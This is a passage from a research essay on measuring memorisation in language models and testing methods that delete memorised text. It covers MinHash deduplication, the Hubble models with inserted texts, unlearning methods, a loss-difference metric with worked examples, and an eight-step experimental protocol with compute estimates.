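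Grouping near-copies requires a looser comparison than a hash. A common one is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct short token sequences that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. MinHash estimates it without comparing every pair of texts in full, and Borkar and colleagues used it with a threshold of 0.8 to deduplicate their data. How many near-copies this catches depends on the length of the sequences. If they are five tokens long and 10 per cent of a text's tokens change at random, only 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, of the sequences survive, and the similarity is about 0.42. The 0.8 threshold would catch such copies only if about 2 per cent of the tokens or fewer had changed. A lower threshold finds more near-copies but can also group documents that share only boilerplate, and deleting one would then delete the others.

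The right grouping also depends on what the developer has to delete. Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of each made-up biography. An attacker who knew only a person's name could infer that person's details more accurately from the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases than from one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies repeated many times. To remove those details, the developer needs to group all the paraphrases together, however little wording they share.

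Low copy counts do not rule out memorisation either. Pythia memorised some sequences from five or fewer copies. Eichin and colleagues found that, within the first 1 per cent of training, its loss on these sequences fell below its loss on comparable ones. If the count covers only exact copies, near-copies may explain some of these cases. The study left out code because much of it was boilerplate.

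### What the Hubble models offer

A test needs text that appears a known number of times in the training data, and the simplest way to get this is to insert the text. Wei and colleagues did this in October 2025 with the Hubble models. The eight main models come in two sizes (1 and 8 billion weights) and two training lengths (100 and 500 billion tokens), with a standard model and one with insertions for each combination. The inserted texts include test questions, court cases, chats, made-up biographies, and 1,000-character passages from old books and recent Wikipedia articles. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though smaller datasets used fewer of these levels.

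Wei and colleagues wanted more than 1,000 texts each at zero copies and one copy, based on a statistical power calculation. At 256 copies they typically used a tenth as many texts as at one copy, because losses vary less once a model has strongly memorised the texts. The copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, and the models trained with them did as well on general benchmarks as the standard models. To check that the kinds of text did not affect one another, they also trained three models, each with only the copyright, privacy or test-question insertions. Each model gave much the same results for its own kind of text as the model trained with all three, so one training run can serve many experiments.

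The models also show how many copies a test needs. The table gives the probability that the largest model has a lower loss on a randomly chosen inserted text than on one left out, where 0.5 is chance.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
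| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that had forgotten everything would score about 0.5 in every row. With one to four copies, the book passages score so close to 0.5 before deletion that a test of deletion has little to detect in any single passage. Averaging over many passages makes memorisation easier to detect. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, the average loss showed memorisation at four copies, while word-for-word recitation showed it only at 16.

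Copy counts do not transfer directly to other models, because memorisation depends on a text's share of the training data. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble run. Larger models also memorise from fewer copies. The Hubble models began to forget the inserted texts as soon as the insertions stopped. If a researcher inserted repeated stories only early in training, ordinary forgetting could remove them and be mistaken for the effect of the deletion method. The insertions should therefore continue to the end of the run, at the same points in every model's training.

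Wei and colleagues used the largest model to test three unlearning methods, including RMU. They split the texts with 256 copies into a half to forget and a half to keep, and tested book passages and biographies separately. An ideal method would reduce the model's memory of the first half to the standard model's level and leave its memory of the second half unchanged. All three methods weakened memory of the first half, but they also harmed memory of the second half and performance on texts with no copies. SatImp, the best of the three, came closer to the ideal than RMU but was still imprecise. These methods edit ordinary models after training, so the results do not show how well a model designed for isolation would do.

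### How random assignment supplies a reference

Random assignment makes the texts that get no copies as difficult, on average, as the texts that get some. The texts with no copies can therefore serve as the reference for all the others, so there is no need to retrain the model without each text in turn. The losses on both groups come from the same model, so any general skill it gained from the insertions affects both.

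The biographies show why both losses should come from the same model. The models with insertions predicted even the biographies with no copies in the training data better than the standard models did, because all the biographies follow a template that the models with insertions had learned from the inserted ones. If a deletion removed the details of every inserted biography but left the template, comparison with the standard model would still suggest that some memorised text remained.

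The standard model is useful for correcting differences in difficulty between texts. A researcher can subtract its loss on each text from the edited model's loss, average the results within each group, and take the difference between the groups:

$$\delta=\overline{\left(L_{\text{edited}}-L_{\text{standard}}\right)}_{\text{inserted}}-\overline{\left(L_{\text{edited}}-L_{\text{standard}}\right)}_{\text{left out}}$$

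Suppose the standard model has a loss of 1.6 on both groups. After deletion, the edited model has a loss of 1.0 on the inserted texts and 1.5 on those left out. The average differences from the standard model are −0.6 and −0.1, so δ is −0.5. The edited model still has an advantage of 0.5 nats per token that only training on those particular texts can explain. If δ was −1.49 before deletion, about two thirds of the memorised advantage is gone.

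Subtracting the standard model's loss also reduces the number of texts needed. For two groups of n texts each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about

$$1.96\,s\sqrt{2/n}$$

on either side, where s is the standard deviation between texts. If raw losses have a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, a margin of 0.05 takes about 490 texts per group. If subtracting the standard model's loss reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, it takes 31. The two standard deviations are illustrative, and a small pilot experiment would give the real ones. The interval also covers only differences between texts. Chance differences between training runs affect all the texts at once, so measuring them takes several runs. Shilov and colleagues, for example, averaged their results over five.

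Random assignment can fail when texts are related. Wei and colleagues inserted examples from ELLie, a test of how well models understand sentences with omitted words. Many ELLie examples share their first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. Random assignment gave some of these zero copies and others 16, and the models answered more than half of the supposedly unseen examples correctly, while the standard models answered almost none. This happened even though the examples had passed a check for duplicates, and Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study dilution. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity (2025)* also warns that a text's influence on the model's prediction of that same text can be a poor measure of memorisation when near-copies exist. Researchers should therefore assign related texts as a group.

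### The test in order

No published study appears to have combined all of the following steps for a method that isolates memorised text during training.

1. **Choose the texts.** Include books, news, code and personal data, with some whole chapters as well as short passages. Documents written after the main training data was collected are best, because it can't contain them. At least one kind should be scarce in the main data, such as specialist medical articles, so that repeating it teaches the model something general.
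2. **Group related texts.** Put near-copies, paraphrases and texts that quote one another into the same group, and remove stray copies from the main training data. For longer documents, Wei and colleagues looked for exact matches half as long as the inserted text, which would miss a copy with small changes throughout.
3. **Assign the groups at random.** Use copy counts from 0 to 256. For some groups, replace exact copies with altered ones or with quotations inside other documents, to test how well the method copes with them.
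4. **Train four models.** They should start from the same random weights where their designs allow, and train on the main data in the same order. One is an ordinary model with all the copies, another uses the isolation method on the same data, a third sees each inserted text once, and the last is a standard model without insertions.
5. **Set the rules in advance.** Use a fifth of the groups to choose the settings, such as the number of sinks, and keep the rest for the final test. Decide how small δ has to be, for example within 0.1 nats of zero.
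6. **Delete and measure forgetting.** Switch off the chosen part and calculate δ for each kind of text and each copy count. For personal data, measure the sensitive details separately, since Wei and colleagues found that a model can memorise one detail in a biography and not another. Compare the result with deletions of random parts of the same size.
7. **Measure what the model kept.** On texts of each kind with no copies, compare the edited model with the ordinary one and with the model that saw each text once. Test arithmetic and rare facts as well.
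8. **Run the removal tests.** Change the prompts, round the weights, train the model further and apply probes. Do the same with texts that had no copies, and compare the results with those for the deleted texts.

The texts with no copies are especially useful in the last step. If the edited model relearns deleted texts faster than comparable texts it never trained on, general damage can't be the reason, because it would slow down both. The texts with no copies also help detect prompts that can make a model produce text it never trained on. Cooper and colleagues repeated a published search for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence. The search succeeded with a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made long after the model's training data ended.

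Passing requires the whole confidence interval for δ to lie within the limits set in advance. An interval from −0.4 to 0.1 includes zero, but it also allows for a good deal of remaining memorisation. The result for scarce text needs an interval too. If repeating a kind of text hardly improves the ordinary model's predictions of new examples, the experiment cannot show whether the edited model kept that benefit. The researcher would then have to repeat more text of that kind, but only up to a point. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance fell significantly once repeated data exceeded 3 per cent of the total.

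Training a 1-billion-weight Hubble model on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 GPU-hours, and an 8-billion-weight model took 7,620. At those rates, three runs of each of the four smaller models would take about 13,600 GPU-hours, and one run of each of the four larger ones about 30,500, plus any extra computation the isolation method needs. The whole Hubble project used about 200,000 GPU-hours.

### When retraining costs too much

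The existing Hubble models provide the ordinary and standard versions for testing methods that edit a finished model, without further training. Researchers cannot use them to test memorisation sinks, which have to be present from the start of training. The texts inserted into their training data also include no code or whole books, and few texts with 256 copies remain once a researcher has set some aside for choosing the settings.

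Another option is to continue training a public model on a small dataset that contains randomly chosen texts, as Shilov and colleagues did. This takes far less computation and still gives a reference group. However, the model learns these texts last, which makes them the easiest to extract, so the result may not apply to text it learned earlier. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, two unlearning methods came much closer to removing facts learned in fine-tuning than facts learned in pretraining. An isolation method added at this stage would also have to work with weights already trained without it.

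A researcher could instead run the whole test on models with a few hundred million weights. This preserves every comparison, but small models memorise less from the same number of copies, so the test provides little evidence about texts that a larger model would memorise after a few exposures. Small models are also poor at arithmetic and at recalling rare facts, so damage to those abilities is harder to detect.

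If no training is possible, the researcher can compare the deleted texts with similar texts that the model has never trained on. Cooper and colleagues show that with N such texts, the lowest rate of false alarms a test can guarantee is 1/(N + 1). A rate of 1 in 20 therefore requires at least 19 unseen texts, and 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999. The guarantee applies to one text at a time, so checking 500 texts at a rate of 1 in 20 could produce about 25 false alarms even if the model had memorised none of them. The unseen texts must also have no near-copies in the training data and must match the deleted texts in everything else that affects their loss, which is hard to achieve without random assignment. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training data ended. Later analyses found that differences in date alone could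 distinguish the two groups, so a difference in loss between them might have nothing to do with memorisation.
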